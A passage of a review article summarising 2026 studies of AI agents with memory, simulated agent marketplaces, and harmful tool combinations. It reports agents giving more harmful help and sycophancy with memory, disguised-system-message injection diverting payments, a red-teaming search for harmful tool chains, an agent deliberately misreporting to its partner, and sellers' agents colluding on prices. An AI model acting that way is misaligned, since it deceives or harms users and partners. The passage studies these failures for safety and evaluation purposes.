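*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such notes make a model more likely to help with harmful requests. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, gives the agent ordinary conversation histories from ten fictional users, covering hobbies, work and plans, followed by harmful requests in eight categories. For comparison, the same model answers the same requests without memory. An automatic judge, checked against human ratings, counts how often the model gives harmful help. The researchers combined five memory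 systems with five models and let each system retrieve three memories per request.

| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With the memory system that raised them least | With the memory system that raised them most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
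| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LD-Agent) |

The paper reports a relative increase of 15.8 to 243.7%, or 4 to 22 percentage points in absolute terms. Guo and colleagues attribute the differences to memory design. Mem0, which stores short, abstract notes, usually raised harmful answers less than systems that keep detailed episodes. That fits four of the five models. But A-Mem, one of the detailed systems, raised harmful answers least with GPT-4o and most with GPT-4o mini, so a developer can't judge a memory system's safety without knowing which model will use it.

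The content of the memories, rather than the longer context they create, seems to make the model more compliant. The researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles or illness, and repeated the same harmful requests. Harmful answers rose mainly in the category that matched the theme and stayed level or fell in others. In the paper's main example, memories of hiking lead the agent to treat a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires.

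PS-Bench tests conversation, so it doesn't show that an agent with memory will call a harmful tool. But its results suggest developers shouldn't assume that a model that refuses a request in a standard safety test will still refuse it after months with the same user.

### Irrelevant preferences in correct calls

An agent can choose the right tool for a legitimate task and still fill in the wrong values because of something it remembers. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When this user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, the agent sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

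Their benchmark has 105 such scenarios, three for every combination of five personal traits (impatience, frugality, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk and self-reliance) and seven professional fields. Each scenario names the parameters that matter for safety, security or performance, and the values that would make the result worse. The model makes the call without memories, with neutral memories about daily life, and with memories that show the trait. If P is the set of parameters that matter and D is the set that switched to a worse value than in the call without memories, the degradation rate is

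r = |D| / |P|

and the drift is the rate with trait memories minus the rate with neutral ones. Subtracting the neutral rate removes changes that any memory, or chance, would have caused.

All eight models drifted, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates were 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with trait memories. The effect also persisted in three widely used memory systems. These often stored a preference without its context, so that a remark about novels became a general rule about speed.

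These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues had a model rewrite each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The rewritten memories often shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers moved each set of memories to a different scenario with no shared terms, drift fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Matching words therefore caused much but not all of GPT-5.4's drift. It is unknown how often ordinary users' memories cause drift in ordinary tasks.

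An experiment on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B helps explain the effect. The researchers compared the model's activity under an instruction to favour a trait, such as speed, with its activity under the opposite instruction. Trait memories shifted the activity in the same direction as the instruction to favour the trait. When the researchers shifted it back, the correct value returned in 49 of 66 drifted calls. Memories about the user's habits therefore seem to act partly as instructions.

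The problem extends to real tools. An automatic scan of 6,062 tools in the registry Smithery flagged 10% as having a parameter that a user's trait could shift. The researchers then tried to cause drift in random samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 and 3 respectively. These rates imply that someone who searches for the right memories could cause drift in about 14% of the tools. In one tool for creating software projects, a user's comfort with risk changed a project's visibility from private to public, which would have exposed code subject to medical privacy law.

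Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's rate only from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate filter removed every trait memory from the benchmark, where personal and professional matters never overlap. On 50 harder cases, the filter let through 10% of the irrelevant memories and kept only 61% of the relevant ones. In one hard case, the user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his defence of animals. That memory is relevant to planning a meal, but to detect this a filter must infer that the user is probably vegetarian.

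The Lisbon traveller's frugality is relevant when the agent books their own holiday, but not when they ask it to book a flight for a client who may need to change the date, because a cheap non-refundable fare would be the wrong choice.

### The same failures in a working personal agent

In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on both of these benchmarks and on a third that covers misuse of memory. They used three memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and can call tools. They also tested for sycophancy, in which the agent agrees with a user's stored beliefs when it should be objective, and for leakage of memories from one part of the user's life into another. The table gives failure rates for three of the models, first without memory and then with OpenClaw's memory.

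| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse tool parameters | 28.6%, then 37.1% | 45.7%, then 82.9% | 22.9%, then 77.1% |
| Sycophancy | 2.5%, then 8.5% | 20.0%, then 42.5% | 19.5%, then 42.0% |
| Help with harmful requests | 0%, then 14.0% | 2.0%, then 11.5% | 0%, then 22.0% |
| Leakage between areas of life (with memory only) | 2.0% | 35.5% | 25.0% |

Every rate rose with memory, but the absolute rates for tool parameters are probably too high. The six models failed 23 to 54% of the time even without memories, when memory could not have caused any drift. Dabas and colleagues used fixed rules to compare each call with the same model's call without memory. Zhang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o mini rate how far each call deviated, and it probably counted many ordinary choices as failures. Their paper's introduction also gives a memory-free rate of 5.1%,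 which its own results contradict. The increase over the memory-free rate is therefore more useful, ranging from 8.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 to 54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of memory system. Leakage rates across the four systems were 1.5 to 2.0% with GPT-5.1 and 71 to 81% with Qwen3 8B. On the harmful requests, each system averaged between 19 and 23% over the six models, compared with 3% without memory.

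Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to how memory systems search, since a memory can resemble a request in wording and still be inappropriate for it. Their remedy, MemGate, is a small network that adjusts each candidate memory's score according to the request before any memory enters the model's context. With GPT-4o mini on OpenClaw, it reduced leakage from 27.0% to 3.5% and harmful help from 16.8% to 4.4%. Scores on a standard test of long-term memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the safety gains did not come from simply discarding memories.

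### When memory serves the user

These costs might be acceptable if memory reliably gave users what they wanted. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested this for interaction preferences, such as how much a person wants an agent to explain and whether it should ask before acting. Their benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users based on anonymised characters from two television comedies. Each has 14 preferences, which may differ between work and private life. Across 99 sessions, the users react to what the agent does without stating their preferences as rules, and five of each user's preferences change. The agent must then apply the right preferences in new situations.

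| Memory | Correct settings |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS | 50.0% |
| A single memory file | 59.2% |

The first three systems in the table search their stored notes for material similar to the request. None did noticeably better than having no memory, although the notes often contained the answer. In the cases the researchers traced, all three systems had stored the user's objection to an unwanted reminder, but a search on the topic of the new task returned the earlier task instead of the objection. In a sample of 334 decisions with these systems, the model's input included an applicable preference only seven times.

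The file did better because the model received all of it every time. It also helped the agent keep up with changes. But it made the agent worse at separating work from private life. When a user wanted different treatment in the two settings, the agent got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. Li and colleagues used four fictional users, so the exact figures could differ for other people. The failure resembles tool-drift, since in both cases a preference loses the context in which it applied.

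Interaction preferences can limit over-sharing, as in "Ask me before you send my phone number to a new company." If memory systems lose such preferences, a tool like ArguShield will either keep asking the same question or need a separate place to store the answer.

Personalisation works much better when the preference is explicit. Accuracy rose to between 96 and 100% when the researchers put the correct setting directly in the model's instructions. Preferences about content are also easier for agents to handle than preferences about manner. Li and colleagues cite another benchmark, PERMA, in which agents with the same kinds of memory system correctly answered most questions about users' content preferences. Agents therefore do best with a stable fact that bears directly on the task and that they can state as a requirement, such as an aisle seat or space for a wheelchair. The traveller can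 check that the ticket meets it. Memory is least trustworthy when the agent has to infer a preference from past reactions and decide for itself where it applies.

### Better or worse providers for different users

None of these experiments tests whether a stored profile sends some users to worse providers than others. In the tool-drift scenarios, the agent has only one tool to call, and Dabas and colleagues note that they did not study whether memories affect the choice between tools. The mechanism they found could still affect that choice. If a note about cheap takeaways can lower a safety setting, it might also steer a user towards a cheap provider with poor refunds. Over-sharing could also leave some users with worse deals, because a provider that learns a traveller's income or price limit can adjust its offer after being chosen.

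A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent the same flight request and the same five tools, one of which adds a hidden fee, and change only the postcode, occupation or spending habits in the user's stored profile. They would shuffle the order of the tools, repeat each request many times and compare how often each kind of user ended up with the hidden fee. They would use the same model throughout, because some users have agents built on weaker models, which is a separate source of inequality.

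The result would be harder to interpret. Sending a wheelchair user to a provider with better assistance is good service, even if other users would be sent elsewhere. Sending a frugal user to a cheaper tool may be what that user wants, or it may be a worse deal that they would reject if they saw the alternatives. The hidden fee avoids this ambiguity because no user would choose it. When no option is clearly worse for everyone, the test would also have to show people the options and ask which one they would have chosen.

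## Simulated markets of agents

In a test of a single choice, the five flight-search tools keep the same prices and no other agent is booking. In a market, sellers reply at different speeds, run out of capacity, change their prices and earn reputations, so each agent's choice alters what the next agent finds. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) therefore proposes judging agents by whether they attract and keep users under competition, rather than by one-off scores. Several groups have built simulated markets of language-model agents. The models make the choices, but the researchers write the rules on capacity, prices and reviews, and some of the results depend heavily on those rules.

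### The first acceptable offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which each customer has an assistant agent and each business (a Mexican restaurant or a contractor) has a service agent. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant searches for businesses and gets a list of names and descriptions, ten to a page. It then messages some of the businesses, whose agents answer questions and send proposals with items and a price. The assistant buys by paying for a proposal.

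Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as parking. A purchase that lacks any of them is worth nothing, so the customer's gain is

V × F − P

where V is the value of a complete order, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a complete order at $18 brings a gain of $22, while a $15 order from a restaurant without the required parking brings a loss of $15. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains.

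Assistants using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when search returned the three best-matching businesses. When the assistants had to write their own search queries, the commercial models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores amenities.

The order in which proposals arrived had a very large effect. Every model accepted the first proposal it received 60 to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5, so the paper's headline claim of a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed is too high for that case. Position in the search results mattered much less. With three identical businesses, the leading models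 chose each position about equally often, though the small Qwen3-4B picked the last one 57 to 67% of the time.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent asks five flight-search agents for fares under 300 euros. One replies within a second with a fare of 290 euros, and another replies two seconds later with 240. If the traveller's agent pays for the first offer within its limit, it never compares the two. The slower seller gains nothing from its lower price, and the faster one has little reason to go below 290. Sellers would do better to spend money on faster replies than on better fares. Faster replies may even be worse, because searching more airlines takes longer.

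Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good, so these selection rates don't measure how much customers lose. Some welfare results suggest that the models sometimes compare offers. Given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a random pick among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that always took the first suitable offer could beat a random pick only if the cheaper businesses happened to reply first.

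Longer search results lowered consumer welfare. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 reduced it by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor proposal early and accept it. That could apply to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which messaged every business on the list. But most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, so welfare probably fell because they contacted the wrong ones.

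The researchers also tested dishonest descriptions, with invented awards, fake customer numbers, warnings of food poisoning at rivals, and instructions disguised as system messages. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of it, but still had one of the strongest preferences for the first proposal, so a model that resists attacks doesn't necessarily compare offers before buying.

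Agents in this market don't remember earlier purchases, so the simulation can't show whether fast sellers would increase their lead over time. Its models also date from 2025 or earlier, but order effects remain a concern in newer work. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats overcoming the first-proposal effect as a precondition for telling what a model prefers.

### Fifty shippers with one favourite

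*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which 50 shipper agents each send one load a day for 30 days, choosing among 20 carriers. The agents run on GPT-5.4 mini by default, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for comparison. Each agent sees the carriers' prices, ratings, sizes and specialties, and ranks three of them. The load goes to the highest-ranked carrier with room left that day. If all three are full, the load isn't shipped and the shipper bears a delay cost. Carriers whose demand exceeds their capacity raise their prices the next day, and every delivery produces an honest review.

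The researchers measure concentration by first choices, not completed deliveries. Each first choice adds one point to a carrier's total, and all totals shrink by 5% at the end of each day, so a choice loses half its weight in about two weeks. Concentration is then

κ = points of the three largest carriers ÷ points of all carriers

If the top three carriers hold 300 of 700 points, κ is 0.43. An even split among 20 carriers would give 0.15, and random choice gives about 0.18 because some carriers get more points by chance.

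On the first day, κ averaged 0.79. The most popular carrier got between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run, although an average carrier has room for only about three loads a day. The agents had the same preferences. They were not imitating one another, since they had no history yet and could not see each other's choices. For any given set of carriers, the models from all three vendors had the same favourite. In one set, it was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, which is a sensible choice for any one shipper but a problem when so many agents make it at once.

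The market then reversed much of the pile-up, and κ settled at about 0.43. In one run, the favourite's price reached the ceiling by day 13 and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Shippers paid for this correction, because the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale and their surplus (the value of the service minus what they paid) halved. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite's share fell more slowly but ended at about the same level. Limited capacity therefore dispersed the demand, and the speed of price changes affected how quickly.

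Concentration also depended on how many carriers the platform showed each agent. With GPT-5.4 mini, κ ended between 0.26 and 0.31 when lists had up to ten carriers, but rose to 0.40 with 15 and 0.43 with all 20. Part of this rise is mechanical, because a random list of three carriers out of 20 includes an agent's favourite 15% of the time. When the researchers replayed the agents' first-day habits without any market response, the top three carriers' share rose from 44% to 80% as the lists got longer. The model also mattered. With the same lists, κ stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 at every length for Claude but reached 0.51 for Gemini. Shippers' surplus fell with longer lists for all three models.

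The most effective remedy was to show agents how much capacity each carrier had left that day. This lowered κ by 0.15, to 0.29 (or by 0.17, measured against a larger set of runs), and raised shippers' surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. Agents that chose later in the day could see that the favourite carrier was full and go elsewhere, so fewer loads went unserved. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, so the shippers' gain was not just a transfer from carriers.

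Mixing models from the three vendors, keeping the list in a fixed order and displaying carriers' popularity had no clear effect, though five runs of each may be too few to detect a modest effect. But mixing models would probably not spread demand much if they all favour the same carrier.

The first-day pile-up is probably larger than it would be in practice, because all 50 agents have the same instructions apart from a stated priority, such as cost or reliability. Ezaki and colleagues therefore consider it an upper bound. Unreliable carriers also deliver as well as reliable ones in the simulation, so agents lose nothing by ignoring ratings. For software tools, the assumption of limited capacity matters more, because a favourite that never fills up would not push agents towards its rivals, and the initial concentration might persist.

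### Platforms that oversell

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which sellers can advertise, unlike the freight carriers. A user's agent sends a shopping request to six platforms, and each returns one product with a short recommendation. The agent ranks the best three, and a simulated user buys one or none. Two platforms stress evidence and limitations, two give a balanced account, and two exaggerate by praising the product confidently and playing down its drawbacks, without inventing facts.

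The main comparison uses 12 simulated users and 1,200 requests in each of three product categories. The researchers based the requests on real Amazon purchase histories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash simulates the users, agents and platforms. The researchers measured how often each kind of platform ranked first and how often the user bought the "target", a product the real customer had bought and rated highly.

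The exaggerating platforms made a third of the recommendations but won 73 to 78% of first places. They did even better when several platforms offered the same product. When every platform stocked every item, at least two kinds of platform recommended the top-ranked product in 87% of cases, and the exaggerated version won 97.5% of the time in those cases. This situation closely resembles that of five flight-search tools that offer identical fares.

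Hong and colleagues then gave each user's agent a record of how reliable each platform's past claims had been. After a purchase, a model compared the platform's claims with the user's simulated review and judged the accuracy of the claims rather than the user's satisfaction. In one case, a platform warned that a speaker was designed for bass and might respond differently from a guitar speaker. The user was disappointed by the sound and returned the speaker, but the platform still got a high reliability mark because it had disclosed the problem.

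With these records, the exaggerators' share of first places fell to 36 to 41%, only slightly above an even one-third share, and the rate of target purchases rose by 5.8 percentage points. The result depends on the model that ranks the products and judges the claims. With GLM-5.2 in the sports category, the exaggerators' share fell from 46 to 22%, so exaggerating put them at a disadvantage.

An agent could also learn from other users' purchases. The table shows how much this helped in the first 50 rounds, where each round is one user's request.

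| Purchases the agent can learn from | Exaggerators' share of first places |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Its own user's | 56.7% |
| Those of users with the same shopping style | 47.6% |
| All users' | 39.3% |

In rounds 101 to 200, the three kinds of record gave results within 4.6 points of each other, and over the full run they led to almost the same rate of target purchases. Shared reputation helps early because 12 users gather evidence about 12 times as fast as one. Later reports add little because each platform keeps the same style throughout, so a few records are enough to reveal it.

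For a real user, however, the early period could last for years. If 100 rounds are spread evenly over 12 users, each user makes about eight requests. Someone who books two trips a year would take four years to make that many, and sharing would help throughout. Sharing would help again whenever a platform changed its style.

Adding platforms made users less likely to buy the right product (the target). When the number of platforms rose from six to 24, the target was 8.0 percentage points more likely to be among the recommendations, but users bought it 13.0 percentage points less often because more products competed for three places. With six platforms, users whose agents asked all of them still bought the target more than four times as often as users who entered one at random, mainly because most platforms did not stock it.

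### The same deal on different terms

Users can also get unequal terms because of the model behind their agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between a buying agent and a selling agent, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents bargained for up to ten rounds over a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Neither agent could choose another partner, so the experiment is about the terms of a single deal. Its main measure of fairness is the buyer's share of the combined profit.

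When the same model played both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures can't show whether Qwen models are good buyers or poor sellers, so the researchers also paired the three vendors' top models with one another. The buyer's shares in those pairings were as follows.

| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
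|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max is both the strongest buyer and the weakest seller. It gets the largest share of any buyer against every seller, and concedes the most of any seller to every buyer. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, where the buyer and seller are different models, partly because it averaged 66.7% as a buyer. But that average includes negotiations with Qwen3-Max as the seller, and Qwen3-Max's own average as a buyer doesn't, because a model never faces itself in mixed pairings.

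These differences are large enough to matter to users. Against the same Gemini seller, a buyer whose agent runs on GPT-5.2 would get 43% of the gains, while one using Qwen3-Max would get 61%. Neither buyer would be likely to notice the difference, because each sees only their own deal. No vendor is best for everyone, since the Qwen user would do badly when selling.

Weaker models also cost their users money. The agents had instructions to refuse any deal that would lose money, but one side accepted such a deal in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the top ones. Most of these deals involved GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that do not reason before answering. Liang and Xu also cite Project Deal, a demonstration in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' real belongings, and the more capable agents sold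 for more and bought for less.

Liang and Xu conclude that patience has the strongest influence on how the agents divide the gains. They told both agents how much each side's profit would shrink with every extra round, and the more patient side, whose profit shrank more slowly, usually got more. Patience accounts for 90% of the variation that their analysis explains, but the analysis explains only about 15% of the total and leaves out the model's vendor. The buyer's share was 40% when the seller was much more patient and 71% when the buyer was, a difference about as large as the gap between OpenAI's and Qwen's averages. An agent that reveals its user's urgent need to travel may therefore get a worse price, whichever model it runs on.

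*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studies double auctions, in which many buyers and sellers post the prices they will accept. It reports that trading among language models approached the competitive price less closely than trading among people. The models' behaviour also varied by model family and by whether they were buying or selling.

### Shared preferences, feedback and newcomers

Choices can become concentrated because agents respond to earlier choices or because they have the same preferences from the start. In these simulations, shared preferences were the main cause. The freight agents converged before they had any history. When ratings were frozen, so that choices could no longer affect them, κ ended at 0.43, compared with 0.46 when ratings kept updating. The assistants in Magentic Marketplace favoured early proposals without any memory of past sales, and the exaggerating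 platforms won most first places when agents had no records.

Training may be one source of these shared preferences. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between agents that used the same model to make forecasts. With correlation ρ, n forecasters provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4, and adding more barely raises the figure. The study attributes much of the correlation to preference optimisation, in which developers train a model to produce the answers that people or other judges prefer. In its main comparison, this training raised the correlation by 0.24 for a small model and 0.28 for a large one.

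Models may also be poor at diversifying when it would benefit them. In the games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded making different ones, whereas people varied theirs.

Feedback mostly spread choices out in the freight and platform simulations, whereas in the simple models of popularity it could make an early lead grow. This is because a full carrier, a higher price or a record of broken promises gives agents a reason to look elsewhere, while a high usage count encourages them to choose what others have chosen. Only the freight study tested a display of popularity, and its five runs showed no clear effect. An early lead could therefore still keep growing in a registry that ranks tools by use, especially if the tools never run out of capacity.

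Limited capacity also helped newcomers. Freight carriers that started without reviews got work in the simulation because the favourites were full, although a common prediction is that such carriers never get the work they need to earn reviews. Another carrier, with a true reliability of 0.90 but a starting rating of 0.25 from only four reviews, carried 81 loads during the month and ended with a rating of 0.84. A new flight-search tool would not get this help if its established rivals could handle every request.

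The rules of a market can make entry easier or harder. *Holos* (2026), a system that assigns tasks to agents, added a strong and a weak agent halfway through a simulation. The strong newcomer soon got more calls than the established agents, while the weak one quickly lost its standing. This shows that a credit system can let good newcomers in, but Holos's designers built it to do so and ran the test themselves. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market, is harsher because it regularly removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. A capable agent that earns slowly at first could be removed before it builds a reputation.

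Making entry easy also helps dishonest sellers that return under new names. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) asks selling agents whether they would offer poor quality at the start, while buyers cannot see their history. In the simulation by Hong and colleagues, platforms keep the same identity throughout, so one that exaggerates cannot escape its record. If it could return under a new identity, it might regain much of its early advantage each time. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) addresses this problem of reputation without persistent identity. Shared records also depend on honest reports, which the simulations assume. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found feedback that looked templated or automated on one public reputation system for agents.

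## Experiments on harm from combinations and interaction

In the simulated markets, users lost out because sellers exaggerated or because too many agents tried to use the same carrier. Harm can also arise when nobody is competing and every part works as its provider intended.

Suppose an agent has a calendar tool that shows entries only to their owner, and a messaging tool that sends exactly the text it receives to exactly the people named. Each would pass a safety test. The owner can't make Thursday's meeting at two and asks the agent to let the team know. The agent checks the calendar, finds "2 pm, fertility clinic", and gives the team that reason. It has disclosed a private appointment to the team even though both tools worked correctly.

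### Why safety does not add up

The rule that failed here concerns the path from one tool to the other. A test of the calendar tool can show who receives an entry but not what the recipient does with it, and a test of the messaging tool can't show where the text came from. A calendar tool that never revealed entry titles would make the pair safe, but then the agent couldn't tell its owner what they have planned for Thursday.

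The agent seems partly to blame, since a careful assistant would have left out the reason, but it may have passed its own tests with other tools. What counts as careful also depends on facts outside the request, such as who reads the team's messages. A complete test would therefore have to cover the agent, its tools, the request and the state of the user's accounts together. This is impossible at scale, because a set of 914 tools contains 417,241 pairs and more than 760 million possible sequences of three calls. In an open ecosystem, the two providers may also never have heard of each other, so neither would think to test the pair.

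This argument shows that testing parts separately cannot guarantee that their combination is safe, but it does not show that most combinations are dangerous. Two other claims about systems with many agents need different evidence.

| Claim | Example with flights | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen combinations: harmless parts do harm when an agent joins them | An agent emails a booking confirmation, passport number included, to everyone on the trip | Remove one part and see whether the harm disappears |
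| Correlated errors: many agents make the same mistake independently | Thousands of agents misread the same fare rule | Run the agents separately and compare their mistakes |
| Coordinated behaviour: agents respond to one another and reach a joint outcome | Sellers' agents stop undercutting each other | Cut off what the agents learn about each other and see whether the outcome changes |

Adding agents and tools from more developers may reduce correlated errors, but it also creates more combinations that nobody has tested.

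### Searching for harmful combinations

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for dangerous combinations of tools, since nobody can test them all. It covers 914 tools from 30 simulated services, including email, payments and team chat. For each tool, a language model lists what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes or reveals, and what harm could follow. The system then links one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs. For example, it links a tool that creates documents to one that shares files. The resulting map has 29,367 links, about 3.5% of the possible ones.

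The search starts from a tool that could cause a chosen kind of harm and moves backwards along the links at random to build a chain of calls. A model then writes a scenario around the chain, with a harmless request and a starting state in which the chain could do damage. The agent under test isn't told what harm is intended. If harm results, the system looks for variants by replacing tools that weren't essential to causing it. If the agent gets stuck, the system adds the missing steps and tries again. Earlier methods mostly asked a model to propose chains, which favours familiar combinations. The new search used 41.5% of the tools on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC, the more successful of two earlier methods.

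Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios with each of four agents. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged every run, so GPT-5.6 Sol also judged its own runs. Both judges had to agree that material harm had occurred, that its cause was plausible and that all the user's requests were harmless.

| Agent | Harmful according to both judges | Harmful according to at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 28.4% |
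| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 60.8% |

The average under the stricter standard was 19.2%, compared with 10.5% for STAC. In one case, an agent resolving a customer's billing dispute took only steps that were a normal part of the job. It collected payment, address and support records from three services, then posted a summary in a chat channel that an outside company could also read.

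These rates measure how often a deliberate search found harm, not how often users come to harm. After the first request, software wrote follow-up requests based on the agent's replies until harm occurred or the turns ran out. The judges found evidence of harm in the first turn in only 1.1% of scenarios. Real users also make follow-up requests, but they don't keep adjusting them until something goes wrong. Some scenarios also involved more than an innocent combination, because the possible triggers included prompt injection, poisoned memory and a compromised supplier.

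The judges often disagreed. For Claude Opus 4.8, both judges found harm in only about a quarter of the scenarios where at least one did. Claude had the lowest rate of harm and GLM-5.2 the highest, whether one judge or both had to find harm. But Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services, which may have affected its result. Each configuration was run only once.

It is also unclear how many of the failures needed the whole chain. In one scenario, the agent unlocked an unattended car in a public garage, and that last call might have been harmful whatever came before it. Longer planned chains did not consistently lead to more harm. Rerunning each harmful scenario with one service removed would show which failures depended on the combination. Even so, the 192 confirmed cases, all inspected by hand by the researchers, are good evidence that agents from 2026 can do harm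 while carrying out harmless requests.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

X-AgentRed tests one agent at a time. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies 15 kinds of failure among several agents. In some experiments, agents compete for customers, cheap computing time or easy tasks. In others, they pass work from one to the next, pool their judgements or negotiate under conflicting social norms.

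One experiment tests whether agents ask for clarification. When a request was ambiguous, GPT-4o on its own asked what the user meant. As the first agent in a travel or trading pipeline, the same model never asked, in four scenarios with three runs each. For example, it picked one of several towns called Springfield and passed its choice to the booking agents. Huang and colleagues attribute the change to the pipeline. But the first agent was also told to turn the request into an itinerary or an order, and that instruction alone might have stopped it from asking. Running the model with the same instruction and no other agents would show whether it did.

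An agent described as an expert can also override correct advice. In another experiment, five agents prepared a treatment plan in sequence. The second proposed the plan that clinical guidelines recommend, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, proposed a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs with no mention of the doctor's standing, but wrong in all ten when the last two agents' instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though those instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken. Chance would almost never produce this split, so ten runs per condition are enough to show an effect in this pipeline. The description of the doctor resembles the unsupported claims in agent cards.

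The experiment on pooled judgements is harder to classify. Seven agents relied on popular sources that reported a false news story as true, while three checked specialist sources that corrected it. The agent that summarised their views accepted the story in six of ten runs. The seven would probably have made the same mistake without talking to each other, because the researchers gave them similarly misleading evidence. Their errors were therefore correlated, and their opinions deserve much less weight than seven independent ones. But the agents could also see each other's views, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from shared evidence and how much from persuasion.

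Agents may also pass on false information. In an exploration game, one agent could see the value of every square on a map, and its partner depended on its reports. Both were told to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. The informed agent made false reports in all eight runs, 72 out of 128 reports in total. Many understated the value of a good square or overstated that of a mediocre one, which let the informed agent keep the better squares. But in one run it reported a harmful square as a rewarding one, which risked lowering the team's score, so some of the false reports may have been mistakes. An orchestrator that learns a tool's results only through another agent would, like the partner in this game, be unable to check what it is told.

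### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

Huang and colleagues test whether competing agents will coordinate on prices. Three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 each to produce. In each of ten rounds, each agent posts a price and can send the others a short message. The cheapest seller makes the sale, and tied sellers share the profit, so competition should push the price towards 10. A run counts as collusion if prices rise or stay at 15 or above.

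The researchers used three sets of instructions, none of which mentioned coordination, and ran each set five times. The last column of the table gives the range of underlying rates consistent with the result (a 95% confidence interval).

| Instructions to every seller | Colluding runs | Consistent with a true rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 | 1 to 72% |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 | 0 to 52% |
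| The same advice, plus a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 | 15 to 95% |

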